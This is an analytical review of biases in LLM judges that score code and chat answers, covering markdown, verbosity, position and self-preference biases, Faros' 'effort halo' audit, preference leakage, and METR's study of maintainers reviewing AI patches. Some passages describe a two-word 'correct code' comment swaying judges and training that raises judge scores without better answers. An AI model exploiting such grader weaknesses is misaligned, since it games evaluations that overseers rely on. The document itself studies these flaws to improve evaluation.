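The broadest comparison of remedies for these biases, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), mainly concerns prose. Soumik tested nine ways of running a judge, including a plain baseline, with five models. To measure bias, Soumik built pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one kind of answer minus the share in which it picked the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picked the same kind.

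Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. The preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred markdown only 57% of the time, against 73–97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. This suggests that those judges don't prefer markdown just because it is easier to read, though this was a small check. The result also doesn't carry over directly to code, where the versions differ in their comments and names rather than in their use of bullet points or paragraphs.

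Verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of content, varied between judges, and some leaned towards shorter answers instead. When one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but added only filler, Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred the longer one. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12). All five usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete. When Zhao and colleagues added a note to the prompt calling the first answer extended and highly detailed, all three of their judges became less likely to pick it. So if newer models write longer code, their scores could rise or fall depending on the judge.

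Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. Soumik showed judges two identical answers and found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04. Among the small judges that Zhao and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B clearly favoured the first answer and Qwen3-4B the second. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Soumik's judges could declare a tie, the obvious response to identical answers, while the Qwen judges had to choose between two different ones. If an evaluator always put the newer release first, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would prefer it in about 58% of comparisons between equally good releases. Running each comparison in both orders removes that advantage.

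Position swapping doesn't remove a judge's preference for style, because the markdown stays with the answer when the order changes. In Soumik's tests, swapping changed the style scores by no more than 0.06. It can also lower accuracy, because the procedure records a tie when the judge gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer is superficially appealing, this lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73% to 62%.

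Asking judges for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict worked better against style bias. It reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, and it raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. But much of the preference remained, and in the experiment by Moon and colleagues, a two-word comment swayed judges that were already reasoning step by step.

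Combining step-by-step analysis, a rubric and position swapping produced the highest agreement with people of any strategy. On MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions with human preferences, this combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, but the model's preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. An evaluator who chose the judge's prompt by agreement with people alone would therefore have picked a judge that was, if anything, slightly more biased towards style.

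## Do judges favour some models' failed code over others'?

Experiments that edit code can test only the features that a researcher thinks of editing. An audit of failed code leaves everything as the models wrote it and checks whether a judge scores one model's useless solutions higher than another's. It has four steps:

1. Give several models the same tasks, run the tests, and keep the solutions that pass none of them.
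2. Group these solutions by the model that wrote them.
3. Have the judge score each solution without telling it the author or the test results.
4. Compare the groups' average scores.

If all the solutions were equally bad, a fair judge would give every group the same average score, so any gap would be a difference in style offset. Solutions that pass some tests would distort the comparison, because they deserve partial credit on a graded score and stronger models probably produce more of them.

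### The effort halo

Faros, which sells tools for managing AI coding, ran this audit on its own judge in 2026. *The effort halo* is Faros' account of its own product, not a peer-reviewed paper.

Faros uses the judge to compare models on companies' past engineering work, whose original tests often no longer run. One model explores the project and writes a weighted rubric for each task. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the judge then sees only the task, the rubric and a patch (a set of edits to the project's files), and scores the patch from 0 to 1. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with the same basic design.

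The first audit used 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change real software projects. Seven models attempted every task. The average for each model's failed patches, including those that passed some tests, ranged from 0.68 (Gemini Flash Lite 3.1) to 0.87 (Gemini Flash 3).

Faros then kept only the patches that passed no tests, and the models' average scores still differed widely. The top-scoring model averaged 0.86 on these patches, although it had solved only 16% of the tasks. A model that had solved 33% scored lower, even though its failures looked closer to working solutions when Faros reviewed them by hand. Faros doesn't name either model. A score of 0.86 is high for code that fails every test. Human-written fixes that projects had accepted averaged 0.80 in an earlier check of the judge, though that check used a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, so the comparison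 is rough.

Faros calls this pattern the effort halo, because the judge seems to give extra credit to failed code that resembles a thorough engineer's work. The company found it again on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that people have checked by hand. The average scores for complete failures differed by up to 0.10 among four recent systems that each solved between 58% and 68% of the tasks. A system that solved 60% had the highest average, and one that solved 66% had the lowest. The effect remained when Faros changed the judge model or the scoring scale.

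### Could the failed patches deserve their scores?

Code can fail every test and still be nearly right. Suppose one version of the `median` function returns the correct answer inside a one-item list, and another returns the first number it receives. Both fail all three tests from the earlier example, but the first version needs only a small fix and the second needs a new algorithm, so a judge is right to give the first a higher score.

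Faros looked for patches that were close to working but failed every test for a mechanical reason, such as a broken import. It did this on SWE-bench Verified, where it had kept the full test logs. These patches made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures, and removing them barely changed the result.

The evidence from SWE-bench Pro is less reassuring. Faros' *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes 152 patches that failed the tests but scored above the average passing patch. Using the official fix and the test results, an LLM classed 47% of them as near misses and another 23% as valid solutions with a different design from the official one. Many of these patches may have passed some tests, so the percentages don't apply directly to complete failures. Still, on the benchmark that produced the 16% and 33% result, most of the high-scoring failures apparently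 deserved substantial credit.

Valid solutions that the tests reject are a particular problem for the audit. If the tests look for `median` in one file and a model sensibly puts it in another, every test fails even though the function works. A model that often departs from the official design would therefore have a low solve rate and high scores on its "failures", which is the pattern Faros attributes to style. Faros reports that OpenAI's audit found problems in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, most often tests that were too strict.

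SWE-bench Verified seems less affected. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had project maintainers review 31 patches covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid patches for only one issue. But a sample of 27 issues can't rule out a rate of nearly 20%, and wrongly rejected patches would be concentrated among the failed patches with high scores.

What counts as passing no tests is also somewhat unclear. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and should pass afterwards, while pass-to-pass tests pass before the fix and should still pass afterwards. An empty patch passes the pass-to-pass tests, so Faros presumably counts only the fail-to-pass tests.

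Another possible cause is the mix of tasks. A model that solves 33% of the tasks fails on a smaller and probably harder set than one that solves 16%, and some rubrics are easier to satisfy than others. Comparing models only on tasks that both failed completely would remove this difference, but Faros doesn't report doing so.

### The same model in different harnesses

Faros considers its strongest evidence to be a comparison that keeps the model the same and changes only the harness. It had enough public patches to do this for two older models on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the judge's average score for each model's failures.

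| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Tools | 0.62 | no data |
| SWE-agent | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The gap between Agentless and SWE-agent is 0.21 for both models. Faros argues that the gap must come from the code's style, since the model's capability hasn't changed.

But a harness also affects how often a model produces working code. *Agentless* (2024) reports that its harness solved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard page from the HAL team, lists a run with the same model at 38.0%. Some of the reasons have little to do with style. For example, Anthropic describes an editing tool that replaces text only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error message so that the model can try again, which should prevent some botched edits. Agentless ends with a stage that validates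 patches, which probably removes some of the worst ones, so its remaining failures could be better than SWE-agent's. The table also includes patches that passed some of their tests, which makes a difference in quality more likely.

Elsewhere, Faros treats such gaps as differences in quality. In its *The Model Is Not the System* (2026), the open model GLM-5.2 Fast scored 65.46% in Claude Code and 47.98% in another harness, OpenCode, on 211 of the company's past tasks. Faros presents this as a reason to choose harnesses carefully. The gap may reflect better code, a style the judge favours, or both, and we can't tell from the judge's scores how much each contributes.

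Comparing the four recent systems with similar solve rates gives better evidence for a style effect, because their overall capability varies little. But one system's failures could still be closer to working than another's, and Faros gives no margin of error for the 0.10 gap.

### Adding comments and error handling

Models with unexpectedly high scores on failed code also wrote more comments. To test whether the comments raised the scores, Faros changed only the comments in failed patches and had the judge score both versions. Adding neutral comments, or ones that repeated the task's wording, changed the average score by −0.009. Comments claiming that the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003, and removing the model's own comments changed it by −0.006. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

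Logging (code that records what the program is doing) correlated more strongly with over-scoring (0.71) than error handling (0.54) or comments (0.50) did. If these correlations come from the seven models in the first audit, even 0.71 is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Faros tested these features too. A frontier model added about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five professional-sounding comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, without changing the faulty logic. The average score fell by 0.05. Similar additions lowered scores by 0.07 in TypeScript and JavaScript and by 0.03 in Go, and larger additions lowered them further. Scores fell most on rubric items about whether the patch stayed within the scope of the task.

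This looks very different from the experiment by Moon and colleagues, where the two-word comment "correct code" made judges much more lenient. There are several possible reasons:

- **The judge:** Newer judges than the ones Moon and colleagues tested may ignore such claims, but Faros doesn't name its judges, so we can't tell whether they are newer.
- **The rubric:** A claim that code is correct may influence a general verdict more than it influences a specific question, such as whether the patch changes the right function. The rubric can also penalise additions directly through its items on scope.
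- **The code:** The contest solutions were short programs with their comments removed, so an added comment stood out. A patch to a large project gives the judge more to read, and the rubric tells it where to look.

Of these reasons, the rubric seems the most likely to me because it explains both why comments had no effect and why extra code was penalised, but neither experiment isolates its effect. Giving one judge the same commented patches with and without a rubric would isolate it.

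Faros concludes from ruling out these features that the judge responds to a patch's overall structure, such as how it divides up the work and which abstractions it uses. Logging appeared in only about 3% of the real failed patches and error handling in about 10%, so they couldn't have explained a general effect anyway. But Faros acknowledges that its experiments don't test structure directly. Ruling out comments and logging also leaves near misses and overly strict tests as possible explanations.

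An experiment by Crupi and colleagues gives some independent evidence that the structure of code affects a judge's verdict. They took 332 working functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and made small changes that preserved behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or swapping two independent lines. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals were probably random, but we can't tell how many because the unchanged code wasn't judged a second time. The experiment also doesn't show that the judge prefers any particular model's structure.

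### How large does a gap have to be?

The scores on failed patches reflect quality as well as style, since stronger models' failures tend to be better. In an earlier check with about 500 patches, Faros ranked six models by how many tasks they solved and again by how highly the judge scored their failures. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, which with six models means they were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. These patches were not the ones used in the 217-task audit, so the result doesn't contradict the case in which the model with the lower solve rate scored higher.

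Faros estimates that its judge can reliably rank two models when their average scores differ by at least about 0.07, which corresponds to about ten percentage points in solve rate. Faros now treats smaller differences as ties unless a sample of tested tasks supports a ranking. A release whose solve rate is eight percentage points higher than its predecessor's might therefore not reliably score higher.

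In the rankings Faros published in *The Model Is Not the System*, the best setup with an open model led the best one with a proprietary frontier model by 4.71 points out of 100 in June 2026 and by 15.43 in July. If the seven-point limit also applies to those tasks, the June result is a tie, but the open model's setup still leads in July.

An offset on failed code moves the overall average more when models fail more often. If two systems each solve 60% of their tasks and the judge scores one system's failures 0.10 higher for style alone, their overall averages differ by 0.04. If each solves 16%, the averages differ by 0.084, which exceeds the limit. This assumes the judge treats their working code alike. Faros says the effect applies mainly to failed work, but also that a model's offset tends to affect both its stronger and weaker patches.

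Choosing the best of several patches from one model is less risky, because the patches largely share a style and the offset cancels out.

### Bias by author

Crupi and colleagues measured how far judges overrate or underrate code from different authors, using passing as well as failing code. The eight judges in their study assessed one another's functions and the human reference solutions. For each judge and author, the bias coefficient is

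bias coefficient = (solutions the judge accepts − solutions that pass the tests) / all solutions.

If a judge accepts 70 of 100 functions and 40 pass, the coefficient is 0.30. An inaccurate judge can still have a coefficient of zero, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out.

The table shows the results for Java. The last column averages the five most reliable judges, which include both GPT models. (The paper appears to have swapped the labels on its two rows of averages, so this column follows the individual judges' figures.)

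| Author of the code | GPT-4-turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-turbo as judge | Average of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
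| GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Human | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.45 |

GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code the most, by 0.41. Crupi and colleagues found that its verdicts on its own functions differed significantly from its verdicts on other models' functions, but they classed the size of the difference as negligible. For yes-or-no verdicts, "negligible" covers any gap in acceptance rates below about 15 percentage points, and such a gap could still change the order of a leaderboard.

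The coefficients don't prove favouritism, though, because they also depend on how often the author's code works. In the terms of the accept-rate formula, the coefficient is a − p, or

f·(1 − p) − (1 − s)·p.

GPT-4-turbo accepts 72% of working Java code and 50% of failing Java code overall. If it applied those rates to every author, the coefficient would be 0.34 for an author whose code passes 20% of the time and 0.19 for one whose code passes 40% of the time. These values span much of the range in GPT-4-turbo's column, even though the calculation assumes no preference for any author's style.

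The same formula explains part of the gap between humans and models. Crupi and colleagues kept only problems whose human solution passed the tests, so p is 1 for human code. The judge can therefore only underrate human code, and the coefficient can't exceed zero. A coefficient of −0.47 means GPT-4-turbo accepted 53% of the working human functions. Since it accepted 72% of all working Java functions, it must have accepted more than 72% of those written by models.

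That comparison involves only working code, so it is better evidence that who wrote the code affects the judgement. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to an LLM. The problems may also differ in difficulty, because the human solutions cover all 184 Java problems, while the models' cover only those that a model solved.

### Whose mistakes are hardest to spot?

A judge can also be better at telling right from wrong in some models' code than in others'. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with its pairs of right and wrong solutions to programming contest problems. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so any bonus the judge gave for that model's general style would largely cancel out.

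The average accuracy of 12 judges that saw the code with its comments was 79% on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on code by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge, but it too was least accurate on its own code, at 73%, compared with 90% on Claude's.

Part of this gap probably arises because the models' sets contain different problems. A problem entered a model's set only if the model produced both a right and a wrong solution to it, so a stronger model's set leaves out easy problems that the model always solves. The averages therefore can't show how much the style of the model that wrote the code matters.

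The gap between two judges varied with the model whose code they judged. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, the open model QwQ-32B was only 2 points more accurate than RM-R1-32B (61% and 59%). On Claude's code, it was 15 points more accurate (88% and 73%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence the judges, but a better judge's lead could also be larger on easier problems.

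Comments had a small effect here, as they did in Faros' experiments. Removing them lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, although Claude 4 Sonnet became 1.3 points more accurate.

If mistakes by stronger models really are harder to spot, s − f will shrink from one generation to the next.

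## Have newer models adopted the style that judges reward?

A judge's stylistic bias distorts a trend only if the models' style changes from release to release. Researchers could measure this change by giving successive releases of one model the same tasks and counting the lines, comments, error handlers and branches in their code. Security researchers already compare releases in this way. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared how often code from four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama worked with how often it was secure. No published study appears to have tracked coding style across several releases of one family, so the evidence comes from a few pairs of releases and from comparisons between families.

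### Two Claude releases on the same tasks

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. They work for Sonar, which sells SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. They gave both models the same prompts for 4,442 Java tasks and used SonarQube to count features of the resulting programs. One feature was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, which rises with every branch and loop.

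| Feature | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 288,126 | 370,816 | +29% |
| Comment lines | 56,459 | 20,051 | −64% |
| Functions | 27,496 | 46,235 | +68% |
| Lines of code per function | 10.5 | 8.0 | −23% |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 55,485 | 81,667 | +47% |
| Tests passed | 72.5% | 77.0% | +4.6 points |

The newer release wrote more code, with smaller functions and nearly two-thirds fewer comments. A judge that rewards comments would mark it down, which could hide a real improvement, while one that rewards many small functions would mark it up even if the code were no better.

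Some of the extra code may be useful, since Claude Sonnet 4 also passed more tests. The line counts include failing programs, and Sabra and colleagues could run tests on only two of their three sets of tasks. It is also slightly unclear whether the counts include comments. Sonar says elsewhere that they do, but the paper's comment percentages (16.4% and 5.1%) only work out if they don't.

OpenAI's models changed more in length. In Sonar's run of the same benchmarks, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting produced 490,010 lines, 2.3 times as many as GPT-4o, while the pass rate rose only from about 70% to about 75%. Sarkar's *New data on code quality* reports 974,379 lines for the later GPT-5.2 High, but that run used a high reasoning setting, which may explain much of the increase.

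A new prompt can change style as much as a new model can. In *Show and Tell* (2025), a system prompt with coding principles and examples cut the average program from 2,560 tokens (word fragments) to 759, and 317 of the experiment's 320 programs passed their tests. A follow-up request to revise the code made it longer and more defensive, whichever prompt the model started with. So if developers add a review step to a harness between two releases, the style of the code may change even if the models write alike.

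### Do stronger models write more comments?

The largest survey of style, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), compares models with each other, not with their predecessors. It covers 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Among programs that passed the tests on easy problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 94 comment lines for every 100 lines of code, OpenAI's o3 wrote 29, Claude Opus 4 wrote 28 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 0.1. A judge that favours comments could easily rank equally correct solutions by which model wrote them.

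In Huang and colleagues' study, models that solved more LiveCodeBench problems generally wrote longer, more complex code with more comments. Since stronger models are often newer, this suggests a shift towards a more elaborate style, and a judge that gives commented code higher scores would exaggerate the gap between weak and strong models. But the study didn't order the models by release date, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost no comments even though it was strong. On HumanEval, with 29 of the models, the link between correctness and longer code was weaker.

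Error handling varies between models too. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested three models on 150 prompts for construction safety scripts. GPT-4o-mini included error handling in 3.3% of its scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3%. The three models come from different companies, so the figures don't measure change over time.

### Identifying a model from its code

These habits are regular enough for a classifier to identify the model. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) introduced a set of 32,000 C programs by eight models. A classifier in that study told five leading models apart with an accuracy of 94.5% according to *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), or 95.4% according to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026). Guessing would give 20%.

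*Code Fingerprints* (2026) examined which parts of the code revealed the model that wrote it. In its examples, GPT had distinctive variable names, Claude used explicit `if` and `elif` branches, and the models commented differently. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* warns that such fingerprints can change quickly when new models appear. If a classifier can tell two releases of one model family apart, their style has changed, but the features the classifier uses may not affect a judge's scores.

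Some evidence suggests that models are better at the visible parts of style than at the deeper ones. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared models' code with human reference solutions on problems the models had solved. The models' code followed surface conventions such as naming and line length better, but scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. A judge that looks for surface tidiness would overrate such code.

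### How a judge's taste gets into a model

Developers can unintentionally train a model to write in the style a judge rewards. The model writes several solutions to a task, a judge or reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people or judges prefer) scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. If the judge scores solutions higher when they include a documentation line, training makes documentation lines more likely.

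This kind of training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty and r(y) the reward for an output y, the ideal result is a model with

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

If two versions of a program differ only in a documentation line, and the judge adds a bonus b for that line, training multiplies the odds of the documented version by exp(b / β). With b = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that documented 20% of its programs before training would document 65% afterward. If the next release starts from this model and gets the same training, it would document 93%. An evaluation judge with the same half-point bonus would raise the average score by 0.22 points after the first round of training and another 0.14 after the second. Real training only approximates this result.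 A reward based purely on tests would leave the odds unchanged, because both versions pass.

*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) is an early example of training a coding model on a judge's preferences. It collected 10,000 coding instructions with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 14 models, and had GPT-3.5 rank the responses on five coding preferences. It then tuned CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on the rankings. The tuned model beat larger models on the coding preferences and passed more tests on the HumanEval+ benchmark than it had before tuning. Training on a judge's preferences can therefore improve capability as well as style, and the judge's scores alone can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

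A model can also pick up this style from its training data, without a judge rewarding it. *code_transformed* (2025) found that code on GitHub has become more like model-written code since early 2023. Newer models trained on public code are probably learning partly from code that older models wrote.

### Higher judge scores without better answers

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested whether gains in judge preference come with gains on concrete measures. It introduced SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The benchmarks contain 152,380 test items in total, all with known right answers.

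The judge's scores came from Arena-Hard-Auto, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 500 questions with a baseline model's answers. The models tested were versions of Llama 3 8B. All were first trained on example answers, and some then went through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. The table shows the effect of adding preference optimisation for three sets of example answers.

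| Example answers | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score more than doubled for two of the three models, while world knowledge fell for all three. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Magpie's five-point gain in safety was real, so its higher judge score wasn't entirely due to style, but someone who saw only the judge's scores would have expected a much better model.

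Feuer and colleagues then rewrote the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini, instead of GPT-4, judge them. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the judge's score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. When a judge also rated separate qualities, its style rating correlated almost perfectly with its overall verdict. That correlation is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because the same judge gave all the ratings and one may have influenced another.

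SOS-Bench is good evidence that judge scores and concrete measures can diverge during training, but it says little about code. It reports coding results only as averages for eight training datasets, with margins of error of up to 6.9 points and no accompanying judge scores. The models were also small, and the judge evidence comes from a single benchmark. With code, unlike chat, a developer can include tests in the reward, which limits how much a model can gain from style alone.

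### Judges that favour their own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote or that resembles its own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes one explanation, which is that a model rates text more highly when the text is predictable to it, and its own writing is very predictable to it. If newer models write more like the judge, self-preference alone will raise their scores.

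To measure self-preference, researchers have to separate it from quality, because a strong model may pick its own answer when that answer really is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this for 20 models and 100 prompts:

1. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10.
2. Yang and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points, and treated them as equal in quality.
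3. Each of the 20 models judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times.
4. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Stronger models weren't reliably fairer judges.

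Self-preference also differs between two releases of DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral (+0.02), while its successor DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly favoured itself (+0.23). We therefore can't assume that a new judge has the same self-preference as its predecessor.

The baseline doesn't fully remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline in both directions, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that writes and prefers long answers would still appear to favour itself, even if it liked other models' long answers just as much. This matters less for a trend, since self-preference and general style preferences both help releases that write like the judge. A bigger limitation is that only three of the 100 prompts asked for code, too few for any conclusion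 about coding. "Equal quality" also depends on the two scoring models, which may have their own style preferences.

These results bear on the *SWE Atlas* trend, where Claude Opus 4.5 grades earlier and later Opus models. Opus 4.5 could raise the scores of the releases that write most like it if it prefers its own style, or lower them if it behaves like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody appears to have measured which it does on code.

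Models differ in the coding styles they favor. In *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs*, Kotzbauer showed ten models 92 pairs of equivalent Python snippets, in which the more conventional snippet was always slower, and asked which would run faster. Every model got nearly all the pairs wrong, with high confidence, for at least one kind of coding idiom, but the idioms differed between models. Two judges could therefore disagree about whether a new release's style is an improvement.

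### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's writing. Developers often train models on synthetic data, meaning examples that another model wrote. If the judge is related to that other model, it may reward habits that the new model copied. This bias is called *preference leakage*. Tech Times lists three such relationships: the judge and the other model are the same, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

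*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges clearly favoured their student models, meaning models trained on data from the judge. The bias was stronger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions. Code quality is more subjective than correctness, so rubric items about readability may be more exposed to this bias than items about behaviour.

Suppose an open model's first release is trained mainly on human code and its second mainly on code written by Claude. With Claude as the judge, the second release could score higher because its code resembles Claude's, but it might also write better code because it was trained on good examples. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of the gain comes from resemblance, because most labs don't disclose where their training data came from.

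*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that response style and the judge's own later training both affect self-preference and can help reduce it. Yang and colleagues reduced it by an average of 31.5% by having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.

### Newer code that judges mark down

Newer models may also have moved away from the style that judges reward. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped most of its predecessor's comments, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 81.7% of its tests with short, simple code, according to Sarkar. When Feuer and colleagues compressed a chat model's answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them much lower, and a code judge with the same bias would penalise concise models. Longer code can also be penalised. Faros' judge lowered its scores when patches gained extra logging and error handling.

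Even a small penalty could hide the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a pass rate of 72.5%, to Claude Sonnet 4, which had 77.0%. For example, a judge might accept 20% of failing programs from both releases and 90% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working programs, but only 85% of Claude Sonnet 4's because they have fewer comments. The apparent pass rate would then fall from 70.7% to 70.1%.

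## Do tests and human reviewers show the same progress?

A rise in judge scores would be more convincing if test results and human reviews improved too. METR compared the latter two, without an LLM judge, in its March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified. Test pass rates and reviewer acceptance rates both rose over time, but reviewers accepted far less code than passed the tests.

Four active maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The main analysis uses the 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected all the patches that failed.

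The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed the tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the models hadn't been prompted to write proper ones.

### The human baseline

Maintainers disagree about what is good enough to merge, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these but rated them, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

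METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

normalised acceptance = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68.

A model therefore scores 50% if maintainers accept its patches on 34% of tasks. Test scores stay the same because every human patch passes the tests.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score, or 24.2 points below (standard error 2.7) after normalisation. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation.

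The gap is clearly real, but its size depends on a baseline of only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in that baseline. The sample is compatible with a true human acceptance rate from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are already in their projects, and this could have raised the baseline.

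METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review.

### Is the gap growing?

A constant gap wouldn't affect the trend, so METR also compared how fast the two measures rose. It fitted a straight line to each and found that normalised acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold.

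The difference also depends on which models and projects are included. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so acceptance could have risen anywhere from 20 points a year faster than the test score to 28 points slower. Acceptance rose more slowly than the test score in Sphinx (by 21.4 points a year) and pytest (by 23.7), but faster in scikit-learn (by 12.1), although the scikit-learn result could easily be noise.

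Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, it doesn't show that tests are becoming more misleading, because it is roughly what we would expect if maintainers kept accepting the same share of test-passing patches. METR's results with and without normalisation imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and normalised acceptance by about 18. On average, normalised acceptance was 58% of the test score. If that proportion had been the same for every model, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year (58% of 28), which is close to the 18 implied by METR's results.

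### Did merge rates rise during 2025?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws the much stronger conclusion from METR's data that LLMs hadn't improved at programming for over a year. The blog post compares three patterns for the five models' acceptance rates: a steady rise, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a flat line. It tests each pattern with leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the pattern to four models and predicts the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise.

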